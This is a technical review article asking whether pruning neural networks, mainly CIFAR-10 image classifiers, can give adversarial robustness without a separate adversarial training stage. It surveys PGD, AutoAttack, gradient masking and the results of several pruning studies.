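# Adversarial Training and Pruning: Can Neural Networks Be Made Robust Without a Separate Adversarial Training Stage?

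## What do adversarial training and pruning do, and what would it mean to replace one with the other?

Adversarial training makes a neural network harder to fool by adjusting its weights, the numbers that turn an input into an output, using inputs that contain small changes meant to cause errors. Pruning makes a network smaller by deleting weights it can do without. Since 2018, researchers have asked whether choosing the right weights to delete could give a network some or all of the resistance to such changes that adversarial training gives it. Most of this work concerns image classifiers, programs that assign a picture to one of a fixed list of classes. They are usually tested on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes.

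### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed slightly so that a model gets it wrong. In a well-known case reproduced in course slides from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, a classifier labels a photograph "pig" with 91% confidence. After a computed noise pattern, multiplied by 0.005, is added to the photograph, the classifier labels it "airliner" with 99% confidence. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the pattern from −1 to 1, no pixel has changed by much more than one of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital image, and a person sees no difference. Such images can still fool classifiers after being printed and photographed, according to lecture notes from MIT.

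*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives a simple explanation of why small changes to an input can greatly change a model's output. A linear model multiplies each of n input numbers by a weight and adds up the products. An attacker who shifts every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign changes the total by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight. Even when ε is small, this change can be large if n is large. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, n is 3,072. Random noise of the same size changes the total very little, because its effects cancel out on average. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough for the same attack to work.

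Whether a change counts as slight depends on how it is measured. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, the L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change, and the L1 norm is the sum of the sizes of all the changes. The perturbation budget (ε) is the most the attacker may change the input in the stated norm. For CIFAR-10 the usual budget is 8/255 in L∞, so every colour value may move up or down by at most 8 of the 255 steps. Changing all 3,072 values by that much gives an L1 size of about 96 and an L2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the common L2 budget of 0.5 for the same images. Yet an L2 budget of 0.5 would let the attacker move a single colour value by 127 steps, which the L∞ budget forbids. Each budget allows changes that the other forbids, so a robustness figure means little without its norm and ε.

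### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss small, the loss L being a number that grows as the network's answer gets further from the correct label. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put an attacker inside that average:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

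For an image x with label y, the inner maximisation finds the permitted change δ that raises the loss the most. The outer minimisation then looks for weights that keep this worst-case loss low on average over the data distribution D. If training could bring the whole expression close to zero, hardly any permitted change would fool the network, since the loss would be small even for the worst of them.

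Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network. Mądry and colleagues approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats one step:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\big)$$

The gradient ∇L gives the direction in which a small change to each colour value would raise the loss. The sign function keeps only the direction, so every value moves by the same step α. The projection Π pulls back any value that has moved outside the budget. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used a budget of 8, a step of 2 and seven steps, a setting known as PGD-7. Suppose one colour value is 100 in the original image, so the attacker can move it anywhere from 92 to 108, and the random starting point puts it at 105. If its gradient is positive, the first step takes the value to 107. If the gradient is still positive, the second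 step takes the value to 109, and the projection returns it to 108. The other 3,071 values move at the same time, and the procedure recomputes the gradient before every step because it may differ at the new image.

After the seventh step, the procedure computes the loss on the perturbed images and updates all of the network's weights to reduce it, as in ordinary training. It then computes new adversarial examples for the next batch against the updated weights. Danskin's theorem, a result in optimisation, justifies this for smooth functions and exact maxima. Mądry and colleagues conceded that their networks meet neither condition, and relied on the observation that the adversarial loss still fell steadily.

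The extra gradient computations multiply the computation needed for training. Goodfellow and colleagues had used just one gradient step, of size ε, for half of the training objective, but Mądry and colleagues found that when ε is large, a network can overfit to such single-step examples and have no resistance to PGD. Another way to reduce computation is to start from a network that is already trained. In *Empirical Study of the Influence of Adversarial Fine-Tuning on Compressed Neural Networks*, Thorsteinsson, Henriksen and colleagues (2024) reserve "adversarial training" for training from random weights until convergence. They use "adversarial fine-tuning" for training an already trained network on adversarial examples for only a few epochs, or passes through the data.

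### Pruning as the choice of a mask

Pruning is an optimisation problem too, with a different unknown. Piras, Pintor and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Pruning*, a survey of methods that aim for networks both small and robust, give the standard form. Let θ hold the network's p weights, and let the mask m be a list of p zeros and ones. Multiplying the two entry by entry, written θ⊙m, deletes every weight whose mask entry is zero. Sparsity s is the share of weights deleted, so the mask may keep at most k = p(1 − s) of them:

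$$\min_{m\in\{0,1\}^p,\;\|m\|_0\le k}\; \sum_i L(\theta\odot m,\, x_i,\, y_i)$$

Here ‖m‖₀ counts the ones in the mask. A network of 10 million weights at 90% sparsity keeps 1 million.

Gradient descent cannot find the best mask directly, because each mask entry must be either 0 or 1, and there are too many masks to try them all. The simplest workaround is to delete the weights with the smallest absolute values, on the assumption that they matter least. A mask search instead gives every weight a continuous importance score, adjusts the scores by gradient descent while the weights stay fixed, and then keeps the k weights with the highest scores. The loss used to adjust the scores can be computed on ordinary or adversarial images.

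Unstructured pruning deletes individual weights anywhere in the network. Piras and colleagues note that it preserves performance better than structured pruning at the same sparsity, but that regular hardware can make only limited use of the scattered zeros it leaves. Structured pruning deletes whole filters, channels or layers. A filter is a small block of weights that a network slides across the image to detect one pattern. Thorsteinsson and colleagues rank filters by the sum of their weights' absolute values and delete the lowest-ranked ones. Deleting a filter also removes its output and the part of the next layer that processed that output, which leaves a smaller dense network that any machine can run faster.

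The usual order is to train the full network, prune it with a mask, and then fine-tune the surviving weights to compensate for those removed. Some methods do this once, and others repeat it with smaller cuts until the network reaches the target sparsity. Networks can also be pruned during training, in which case weights deleted early can be restored later.

Pruning before training draws on the lottery ticket hypothesis, which Frankle and Carbin proposed in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2018). According to this hypothesis, a dense network with random initial weights contains a sub-network that can be trained alone, from those same initial weights, to match the full network's test accuracy without more training steps. They found such "winning tickets" by training a network, deleting its smallest weights and resetting the rest to their initial values. The tickets did far worse when their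 initial weights were replaced with new random ones.

### Why robust accuracy depends on the attack

Clean accuracy is the share of test inputs that a network classifies correctly when nobody attacks it. Robust accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly under every change within the budget. Computing this would again require solving the inner maximisation exactly, so researchers run an attack instead and count the images that the network still classifies correctly. Thorsteinsson and colleagues point out that this gives only an upper bound, because a better attack than PGD may still cause the network to misclassify some of those images. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had a clean accuracy of 87.3%. At a budget of 8, the same network scored 56.1% under a single-step attack, 50.0% under PGD-7 and 45.8% under PGD with twenty steps.

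Running PGD for more steps does not fix all of its failures. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced failures to its fixed step size and to cross-entropy, the loss it normally maximizes. Multiplying a network's raw output scores by a thousand does not change its decision on any image, because the ranking of the classes stays the same. But it pushes the probability of the top class so close to 1 that the gradient of the cross-entropy loss rounds to zero. PGD then has no direction to follow, so the network looks robust even though it is exactly as easy to fool as before.

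Their remedy, AutoAttack, runs four attacks with settings that nobody has to tune:

- A version of PGD that starts with large steps, halves them when progress stalls and resumes from the best point so far. It climbs the cross-entropy loss.
- The same algorithm with a loss that rescaling cannot flatten: the gap between the correct class's score and a rival's, divided by a spread among the top scores. It aims at nine wrong classes in turn.
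- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that alters the network's answer.
- Square Attack, a random search that uses the network's output scores and no gradients.

An image counts as robust only if all four of AutoAttack's attacks fail on it. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models without random components, and for 48 of them they got a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported. For 13 models the drop exceeded 10 percentage points. One CIFAR-10 model scored 89.48% against the cross-entropy attack and 0.00% against the rescaling-proof one. Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, and *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) still describes it as a popular benchmark. Pruning researchers have been slower to adopt it. Piras and colleagues catalogued 26 pruning methods, some of them older than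 AutoAttack, and found AutoAttack scores for only nine. The rest were tested mainly with PGD.

The rescaled network is an example of gradient masking, in which adversarial examples exist but the gradients do not lead an attack to them. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences accepted that year at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. Seven relied on some form of masking, and new attacks broke six of those completely and one partially. Mądry's adversarial training was also among the nine, and they concluded that it does not depend on masking.

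They also warned that masking is likely if a single-step attack beats an iterative one, if an attack without access to gradients beats one with full access, if random guessing within the budget finds adversarial examples that PGD misses, or if some accuracy remains however large the budget grows. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) applies existing tests to a much newer defence and finds significant masking that the defence's original evaluation missed. A claim that pruning makes a network robust needs the same checks, especially if the network was produced without any adversarial examples.

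### Four meanings of "without a separate adversarial training stage"

Avoiding a separate adversarial training stage can mean at least four things, depending on what the method trains, on which inputs, and at which step.

| Meaning | What the procedure trains | On which inputs | At which step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training, for comparison | All weights | Adversarial examples | The whole of training |
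| (a) No adversarial examples anywhere | Weights; the mask follows from them or from ordinary data | Ordinary inputs only | Training and fine-tuning, with pruning in between |
| (b) Adversarial examples choose the mask | The mask; the weights stay fixed | Adversarial examples | Mask search |
| (c) Robustness inherited from a parent network | The parent's weights; later the mask and sometimes the surviving weights | Adversarial examples for the parent, ordinary inputs afterwards | Adversarial training before pruning, none after it |
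| (d) A short or merged adversarial stage | The surviving weights, or weights and mask together | Adversarial examples | A few epochs after pruning, or one run that also prunes |

Meaning (a) is the strongest claim, and it is rare in the survey by Piras and colleagues. Of the methods they list that prune after training, only SR-GKP uses ordinary training both before and after pruning.

In (b) the attacker's half of the min-max problem survives intact, and only the outer unknown changes, from the weights to the mask:

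$$\min_{m\in\{0,1\}^p,\;\|m\|_0\le k}\; \sum_i \max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta\odot m,\, x_i+\delta_i,\, y_i)$$

The best-known examples of replacing a separate adversarial training stage with pruning are robust scratch tickets, which are sub-networks found within a network whose random weights are never trained. The search for these sub-networks still has to run PGD or a similar attack throughout. Piras and colleagues list "adversarial training" under the method's pruning step and "none" under its training step, so it is accurate to say either that the method uses adversarial training or that it involves no training of the weights.

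Under (c), somebody has already trained a large network adversarially, and the pruned network takes over its robustness by keeping some of its weights or by distillation, which means training the small network to reproduce the large one's outputs. PwoA, another method in the survey, prunes a robust parent and then distils from it. This can save computation if a robust parent is already available, or if one parent supplies many pruned networks, which then share its adversarial training. A single network built from scratch still needs the adversarial training in addition to the pruning.

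Meaning (d) gives up the least of adversarial training. The weights still learn from adversarial examples, but either for a shorter time or in the same run that finds the mask. Thorsteinsson and colleagues shorten the training by compressing a network first and then fine-tuning it adversarially. The methods that Piras and colleagues class as pruning during training use a single run, deleting and restoring weights during adversarial training. That run can still take as long as ordinary adversarial training, in which case it removes only the separate stage.

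## Does pruning on ordinary data alone make a network robust?

A method that uses no adversarial examples at any step ((a) in the table above) would eliminate the computation needed to run attacks during training. Jordao and Pedrini (2021) made the most direct case that such a method exists in *On the Effect of Pruning on Adversarial Robustness*, where they presented pruning as a potential "novel defense mechanism". They built on earlier evidence that large networks are vulnerable partly because they have more capacity than they need. Deleting filters or layers reduces capacity and discourages overfitting, so they expected a pruned network to resist attacks better than the original and classify clean images just as well.

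### Small gains under a single-step attack

Jordao and Pedrini scored every filter or layer of a trained network, deleted the lowest-scoring ones (10% of the filters for ResNet56) and fine-tuned what remained on clean images only. Fine-tuning lasted 200 epochs on CIFAR-10 and 12 on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs.

They tested the pruned networks on three kinds of altered image. The first had a black square over the centre, and the second had changes such as blur or altered contrast. These two kinds are not adversarial examples in the sense used here, because the alterations are the same for every network and are not chosen to fool a particular one. The third kind came from the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), the single-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues, with a budget of 8/255. The FGSM results on CIFAR-10 were as follows.

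| Network | Deleted structures | Change in accuracy under FGSM (points) | Change in clean accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet56 | Filters | +3.68 | +0.60 |
| ResNet56 | Layers | +3.20 | +0.84 |
| ResNet56 | Both | +0.36 | −0.60 |
| MobileNetV2 | Filters | +0.64 | +0.37 |
| MobileNetV2 | Layers | +1.44 | +0.15 |
| MobileNetV2 | Both | +1.05 | +0.17 |
| VGG16 | Filters | −2.21 | +0.89 |

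The largest gain was 4.29 points, for ResNet56 with a different rule for choosing which filters to prune. These gains started from low accuracy. The 3.68-point gain took ResNet56 from 21.60% to 25.28%, so the pruned network still misclassified about three quarters of the images after they were altered by a single gradient step. The tables don't show how much results varied across repeated training runs, so it is hard to know how many of the smaller differences a second run would reproduce.

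The choice of filters also seems to matter little. Five different rules for choosing them gave ResNet56 gains of 3.00 to 4.29 points under FGSM. When Jordao and Pedrini retrained the pruned architecture from new random weights, it still gained 1.64 or 3.64 points, depending on the number of epochs. They also deleted one filter at a time without retraining. About 80% of these deletions brought some gain under FGSM while lowering clean accuracy by at most one point. This fits their idea that excess capacity is the problem, but it fits equally well with the idea that deleting a filter slightly disturbs the network in a way that weakens a single-step attack.

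Jordao and Pedrini also called pruning competitive with leading defences, but they compared it with five ways of augmenting the training data, not with adversarial training. They tested on ImageNet-C, a set of photographs with corruptions such as noise and blur. Pruning the filters of a ResNet50 added 1.14 points, while the best augmentation method added 7.50.

Piras and colleagues object, apparently to this study, that it covers only structured pruning and relies on single-step FGSM, which may make its evaluation unreliable. FGSM can greatly overstate robustness. In *Domain-Aware Pruning*, Sazdar, Tavassolipour and Hosseini (2026) attacked an undefended ResNet-50 with a budget of 8/255, and it classified 65.12% of the images correctly under FGSM but only 5.66% under ten-step PGD. A gain of three or four points under FGSM could easily disappear under PGD.

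### Stronger attacks on the pruned network

Merkle, Samsinger and Schöttle (2021), in *Pruning in the Face of Adversaries*, tested pruning much more widely, though they state at the outset that it "is no defense mechanism". They trained four networks on ordinary images, the largest a ResNet18 on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. They then pruned each network with nine methods, repeatedly deleting half of the remaining weights and retraining to convergence, until one weight in 64 was left.

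They attacked every network in three norms. For L∞ they used PGD with 40 steps. For L2 they used the Carlini-Wagner attack, which looks for the smallest change that causes an error. For L0, the number of pixels changed, they used the Brendel-Bethge attack, which starts from an image of another class and moves along the boundary between the classes towards the original. Each attack used the pruned network's own gradients, as an attacker who knew about the pruning would.

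The following accuracies, in per cent, are for the ResNet18 when Merkle and colleagues deleted the smallest weights across the whole network.

| Test | Unpruned | 50% sparsity | 75% | 87.5% | 93.75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 85.57 | 86.21 | 86.58 | 86.82 | 86.01 |
| L∞, 0.5/255 | 55.23 | 56.88 | 56.25 | 52.42 | 42.81 |
| L∞, 1/255 | 34.77 | 37.73 | 34.69 | 25.78 | 15.78 |
| L2, budget 20 | 34.45 | 34.30 | 32.73 | 30.86 | 23.59 |
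| L0, 120 pixels | 33.91 | 37.19 | 33.19 | 24.22 | 13.44 |

Clean accuracy hardly changes from left to right. But at 93.75% sparsity, the network has lost more than half its robust accuracy at an L∞ budget of 1/255, which checking clean accuracy alone would not reveal.

Merkle and colleagues emphasised the "sweet spots" at 50% and 75% sparsity. Across all attacks and budgets, robust accuracy at 50% sparsity rose by up to 3.36 points and never fell by more than 1.33. But they measured the ResNet18 on only 256 images. If a network classifies 35% of 256 images correctly, the standard error is √(0.35 × 0.65 / 256), or about 3 points. Averaging over five training runs and using the same images throughout reduces the uncertainty somewhat, but the gains are still close to what chance could produce. The losses at high sparsity are far too large to be explained by chance.

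The budgets were also very small. The largest L∞ budget for this network was 1/255, an eighth of the usual value for CIFAR-10, and it was enough to cut the unpruned network's accuracy to 34.77%. Merkle and colleagues assumed that pruning does not cause gradient masking, so they ran only gradient-based attacks.

One of their results does favour pruning. Under the L2 attack, some form of filter pruning made ResNet18 more robust than the unpruned network, even at high compression rates. They called this intriguing but did not explain it. Under the L∞ attack, heavy pruning clearly reduced robustness at every budget they tried.

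### Adversarial examples computed on a different network

An attacker who has only the public, unpruned version of a network needs adversarial examples computed on it to fool the pruned copy too. Vora, Patwari and colleagues (2023) studied this situation in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness of Compressed Deep Learning Models*. They trained four kinds of network on ordinary images and deleted between 10% and 50% of the filters. They then ran seven attacks on unpruned networks and tested both pruned and unpruned networks on the resulting images. They concluded that pruning neither harms nor improves robustness. Under PGD on CIFAR-10, for example, the unpruned VGG19 scored 7.7% and its pruned versions scored between 7.3% and 8.6%.

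All of these scores are below the 10% expected from random guessing among ten classes. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the PGD budget of 0.3 is about 77 of the 255 brightness steps, almost ten times the usual budget. Another of the seven attacks had a budget of 1, the full range. When both networks fail on nearly every image, the test cannot show which is more robust. The conclusion that pruning does no harm also means little, because networks trained only on ordinary images had almost no robustness to lose.

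A few cases showed large gains. With one rule for choosing which filters to delete, removing 10% of them raised MobileNet's accuracy under PGD from 7.4% to 18.3%, and DenseNet121's from 7.1% to 18.4%. At 20%, accuracy fell back to 4.6% and 6.8%.

Transferred attacks have another weakness as evidence. A network resists adversarial examples computed on a different network to some extent simply because the two networks differ. In Jordao and Pedrini's FGSM results, the pruned ResNet56 correctly classified 32.73% of the examples computed on the unpruned one, compared with 25.28% of those computed on itself. The unpruned network did just as well on examples computed on the pruned one, classifying 33.91% correctly, so the pruned network's higher accuracy on transferred examples doesn't show that pruning protected it. *Task dependent Deep LDA pruning of neural networks* (2018) reports that pruning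 helped Inception and VGG16 networks against two attacks, but its adversarial examples all came from a separate ResNet50, so the same explanation could apply.

### A much larger gain in Domain-Aware Pruning

The largest reported gain comes from a method designed for another purpose. Sazdar and colleagues wanted classifiers that work on kinds of picture they have not seen in training, such as sketches when the training images were photographs, paintings and cartoons. They train a ResNet-50 on ordinary images from K such domains, freeze its weights and then learn a mask. For every weight they compute the gradient of the loss separately in each domain, g₁ to g_K, and compare the signs:

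$$S = -\frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{m<n}\mathrm{sign}(g_m)\,\mathrm{sign}(g_n)$$

With three domains, if all three gradients have the same sign, each of the three products is 1 and S is −1. If one gradient has the opposite sign from the other two, one product is 1, two are −1, and S is 1/3. The method subtracts a multiple of S from the weight's learned score and deletes the weight if the result is not positive. Weights whose gradients have the same sign in every domain are therefore more likely to stay. The mask search uses the ordinary loss on ordinary images, so the method fits meaning (a) in the strict sense.

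Sazdar and colleagues compared the dense network with an 80%-sparse version on two datasets, PACS with seven classes and OfficeHome with 65. They attacked both networks with FGSM and PGD at five perturbation budgets. PGD took five steps at the two smallest budgets and ten at the others. The table gives accuracy under PGD in per cent, with the dense network first.

| Budget | PACS, training domains | PACS, unseen domain | OfficeHome, training domains | OfficeHome, unseen domain |
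|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 95.98 → 96.19 | 84.37 → 85.20 | 82.03 → 78.33 | 67.29 → 62.21 |
| 0.5/255 | 81.04 → 91.37 | 61.67 → 75.87 | 56.20 → 66.26 | 39.30 → 47.60 |
| 1/255 | 64.98 → 84.98 | 46.12 → 65.00 | 39.20 → 54.62 | 24.84 → 36.07 |
| 2/255 | 35.52 → 69.32 | 24.38 → 46.24 | 19.11 → 34.49 | 11.60 → 19.79 |
| 4/255 | 15.67 → 40.67 | 11.69 → 21.85 | 8.02 → 15.22 | 5.25 → 8.05 |
| 8/255 | 5.66 → 12.41 | 4.44 → 4.06 | 2.54 → 4.13 | 1.92 → 2.31 |

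A gain of almost 34 points at 2/255 is too large to dismiss as noise. The gains under FGSM were much smaller, at most 9.11 points, and the sparse network did slightly worse than the dense one on the unseen domain of OfficeHome at the smallest and largest perturbation budgets. Both networks fail under PGD at 8/255, where the sparse network's 12.41% accuracy on PACS is below the 14% expected from guessing among seven classes.

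It is unclear whether the gain at smaller budgets is real robustness, because Sazdar and colleagues did not run AutoAttack. Two of the warning signs of gradient masking are absent, since PGD is stronger than FGSM at every budget and accuracy falls towards zero as the budget grows. But PGD could still be failing in the way Croce and Hein found when it uses the cross-entropy loss. The mask search spends up to 100,000 steps lowering that loss on ordinary images. If it does so partly by enlarging the network's output scores, PGD could become weaker without the network becoming any more robust. Running AutoAttack on the two networks would test this with fairly little compute.

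It is also unclear what produced the gain. Sazdar and colleagues hypothesize that weights which respond to a change of domain may also be the ones that attacks exploit. They attacked only the dense network and its sparse version. Attacking a network with the same sparsity but a mask learned without S would show whether agreement between domains contributed to the gain.

### A pruning defence that failed against an adapted attack

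The apparent robustness of at least one pruning defence did turn out to be gradient masking. In *Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense*, Dhillon, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018) proposed deleting activations, the numbers a network's units output for a given image, rather than weights. Each time the network processes an image, the method deletes a random subset of activations, with small ones more likely to be deleted, and scales up the rest to compensate. It needs no fine-tuning, so anyone could easily add it to a trained network. Dhillon and colleagues described defence as a game in which the defender plays at random so that the attacker cannot predict its moves, and they reported higher accuracy under attack.

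The randomness also disturbs the attack. A gradient computed on one pass partly reflects deletions that the next pass will not repeat, so PGD keeps changing direction for reasons that have nothing to do with the image. Athalye and colleagues included this method among the nine defences they examined, and adapted their attack to it. Before each step they computed the gradient on several passes and followed the average:

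$$\bar g = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\nabla_x L(\theta, r_i, x, y)$$

Here rᵢ stands for the random deletions on pass i. The average points in a direction that raises the loss across many possible deletions, so the attacker no longer has to guess which will come next, and the defence failed against this attack.

The networks of Jordao and Pedrini and of Sazdar and colleagues have fixed masks and so no randomness, which means that averaging gradients would reveal nothing new about them. But an attack that works on an ordinary network may do badly on a pruned one for a reason the attacker can remove. Researchers have to look for such a reason before they count the pruned network's higher score as robustness.

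SR-GKP is the only method in the survey by Piras and colleagues that uses ordinary training both before and after pruning. It is a structured method that removes structures based on an importance score, pruning each layer to the same sparsity in a single round. The survey lists only two attacks for it, FGSM and PGD with fewer than ten steps. Piras and colleagues had the code for SR-GKP and another method, but could not fix the bugs or extend the code to the networks in their benchmark, so SR-GKP has no score in their AutoAttack comparison.

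### More robust than an undefended network, or as robust as an adversarially trained one?

Most of the gains above are over an undefended network, which is a very low standard. Some pruned networks are more robust than an undefended one, at least under the attacks researchers have tried and mostly at small attack budgets. Jordao and Pedrini, Merkle and colleagues, Vora and colleagues, and Sazdar and colleagues did not attack an adversarially trained network alongside the pruned ones, so their results can't support the claim that pruning replaces adversarial training.

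Results from other papers suggest that networks pruned on ordinary data are much less robust than adversarially trained ones. Jordao and Pedrini's pruned ResNet56 had 25.28% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a single-step attack at 8/255. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network had 56.1% under the same kind of attack at the same strength, though its architecture was different. The unpruned, adversarially trained ResNet18s that Piras and colleagues started from had between 43.5% and 49.5% under AutoAttack, which is a stronger attack.

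Thorsteinsson and colleagues took networks trained on ordinary images and compressed them, either by pruning or by quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits. Fine-tuning the compressed networks on ordinary images recovered no robustness, but fine-tuning the same networks on adversarial examples for three epochs brought them within about 5% of the robustness of compressed networks that had gone through full adversarial training.

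## Why would removing weights help or hurt robustness?

Deleting a weight removes one path by which a perturbation can reach the output, but it also removes any contribution that weight made to the correct answer. Whether the network becomes more or less robust depends on which effect is larger. For a linear classifier, we can calculate this with simple arithmetic.

### A linear classifier with four weights

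Suppose a linear classifier has the weights w = (2, 1, 0.5, 0.5) and picks one class if its score, the weighted sum of its inputs, is positive and the other if it is negative. One image gets a score of 0.8. As in Goodfellow and colleagues' linear model, the most an attacker can take off the score is ε times the L1 norm of the weights, here 2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 4, so the smallest L∞ change that brings it to zero is

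$$\text{radius}_\infty=\frac{|w\cdot x|}{\|w\|_1}=\frac{0.8}{4}=0.2$$

Deleting the two small weights reduces the L1 norm from 4 to 3. If they contributed nothing to this image's score, the score stays at 0.8 and the radius grows to 0.267. If they contributed 0.3, the score drops to 0.5 and the radius shrinks to 0.167. If they contributed 0.2, the radius doesn't change, because they made up a quarter of the norm and 0.2 is a quarter of the score. Pruning therefore helps on images where the deleted weights contribute a smaller share of the score than of the norm.

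Pruning can improve robustness much less under an L2 budget. The attacker moves the input along w, and the radius is the score divided by the L2 norm of the weights. Removing the two weights lowers that norm only from 2.35 to 2.24, so the radius can grow by at most 5%, and it shrinks if they contributed more than about 0.04 of the score. The norm changes so little because it squares each weight, which makes the small weights that pruning usually deletes count for very little.

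Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Sparse DNNs with Improved Adversarial Robustness*, extended this reasoning from one image to a whole data distribution. For two equally common classes that a linear classifier gets right equally often, they proved that

$$r_2=\frac{t}{2}\cdot\frac{w^\top(\mu_{+}-\mu_{-})}{\|w\|_2},\qquad r_\infty\le\frac{t}{2}\cdot\frac{w^\top(\mu_{+}-\mu_{-})}{\varepsilon\,\|w\|_1}$$

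Here t is the clean accuracy, and μ₊ and μ₋ are the averages of the correctly classified images in each class. r₂ is the average L2 distance to the decision boundary, with misclassified images counted as zero, and r∞ is the accuracy under an L∞ attack with budget ε. A small L1 norm raises the upper bound on r∞ but doesn't guarantee that the classifier comes close to it.

They tested this with linear classifiers that distinguish 1s from 7s in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They repeatedly deleted a third of the remaining weights and retrained. Accuracy under L∞ attacks tended to rise with sparsity. The average L2 distance fell from 2.010 to 2.001 after the first round and did not recover, roughly as the four-weight example would suggest.

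### Many layers, and why the bounds are loose

A deep network has no single weight vector to divide by. Its substitute is a Lipschitz constant, a number L such that the output never changes by more than L times the change in the input. If the correct class leads a rival by some margin, and L is a Lipschitz constant of that lead, then no perturbation smaller than the margin divided by L can put the rival ahead. Computing the smallest valid L is intractable even for simple networks, so researchers use an upper bound instead:

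$$L\le\|w_y-w_k\|\,\prod_{j}\|W_j\|$$

The norm of each layer's matrix W_j is the most that W_j can stretch any vector, with lengths measured in the attack's norm. The first factor is the norm of the difference between the output weights for the correct class y and the rival k. ReLU, the usual activation function, replaces negative numbers with zero and never stretches anything, so it adds no factor.

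Multiplying the layers' norms can give a bound that is far too high, because it assumes that each layer's output points in the direction the next layer stretches most. Suppose the first layer multiplies two coordinates by 3 and 0.1, and the second multiplies them by 0.1 and 3. Each layer has a norm of 3, so the bound is 9, but together the layers multiply both coordinates by only 0.3, which makes the bound thirty times too high. The bound also doesn't account for ReLU switching off many units for any given image, and it has to hold for every possible input, including ones that look nothing like a photograph.

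If the upper bound on a network's sensitivity is thirty times too high before pruning, pruning can lower the bound substantially while the network's actual sensitivity stays the same or even rises.

### Moderate and excessive sparsity in Guo and colleagues' experiments

For ReLU networks, Guo and colleagues proved that the expected Lipschitz constant has an upper bound that falls as the probability of deleting each weight rises. The theorem assumes that weights are deleted independently at random, whereas in their experiments they deleted the smallest ones. It also guarantees very little, because the reduction in the proof comes from the chance that random deletions leave every unit in the last hidden layer inactive, which is extremely unlikely in a layer of a hundred units or more. The theorem does not account for the margin, which pruning can also shrink.

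Their measurements show much larger effects. They gradually pruned two small networks trained on MNIST and two deeper ones trained on CIFAR-10, then attacked them with single-step methods in L∞ and with two stronger methods, DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner, in L2. Unlike the linear classifiers, the deep networks became more robust in both norms as sparsity grew, up to a threshold. The L2 results are better evidence because single-step attacks can badly overstate robustness. But Guo and colleagues noted that the ResNets resisted some DeepFool examples and that more iterations hardly helped the attack, which could be a sign of gradient masking.

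Beyond the threshold, robustness fell sharply, sometimes before clean accuracy did. A follow-up experiment compared two very sparse MNIST networks from earlier compression work with the dense originals.

| Network | Sparsity | Accuracy under single-step L∞ attack | Average L2 distance (DeepFool) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-300-100 | 0% | 26.6% | 1.39 |
| LeNet-300-100 | 98.2% | 38.2% | 1.11 |
| LeNet-5 | 0% | 78.9% | 2.72 |
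| LeNet-5 | 99.1% | 67.9% | 1.74 |

LeNet-300-100 became more robust to L∞ perturbations but less robust to L2 perturbations, so testing in only one norm would have been misleading about the other. LeNet-5 became less robust to both.

Making activations sparse instead of weights, by adding a penalty during training, produced the same rise and fall in robustness. In LeNet-300-100, accuracy under the single-step attack was 28.6% when 45% of the activations feeding the last layer were zero, 39.9% when 76% were zero, and 21.0% when 95% were zero. Clean accuracy stayed within 0.4 points of 98.2%.

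### How compressible layers create sensitive directions

In *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness*, Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues (2025) give a reason why sparsity might hurt robustness. They study easily compressible layers, whether or not anyone compresses them. Such a layer has a few rows (each holding one neuron's incoming weights) that are much larger than the rest, or a few dominant singular values. A matrix's singular values are the factors by which it stretches vectors along a set of perpendicular directions, and the largest is the most it can stretch any vector, measured in the L2 norm.

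Suppose one layer has 100 singular values, all equal to 1, and another has four equal to 5 and 96 equal to 0. Both have a Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of all squared weights) of 10, so neither has larger weights overall. The first layer preserves the length of every perturbation. The second multiplies a perturbation by 5 if it points along one of the four strong directions, and removes it if it points along one of the other 96. Random noise is roughly the same size after either layer, but an attacker who chooses the direction can make a perturbation five times as large after the second layer as after the first.

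Barsbey and colleagues express this as a bound on the largest singular value:

$$\|W\|_2\le\frac{1-\tau}{1-\beta}\cdot\frac{\sqrt{h}}{k}\cdot\|W\|_F$$

Of the layer's h singular values, k are dominant. The others hold a share τ of the total, and β is the relative drop from the largest dominant value to the smallest. In the example τ and β are both 0, so the upper bound is (10/4) × 10 = 25, while the true value is 5. An upper bound alone can't show that compressible layers are sensitive, but the paper's appendix also gives a lower bound, √((1 − hτ²)/k) · ‖W‖_F, which is exactly 5 here. With the Frobenius norm held fixed, concentrating the weights in fewer directions forces the layer's spectral norm up. A similar pair of bounds links dominant rows to L∞ attacks.

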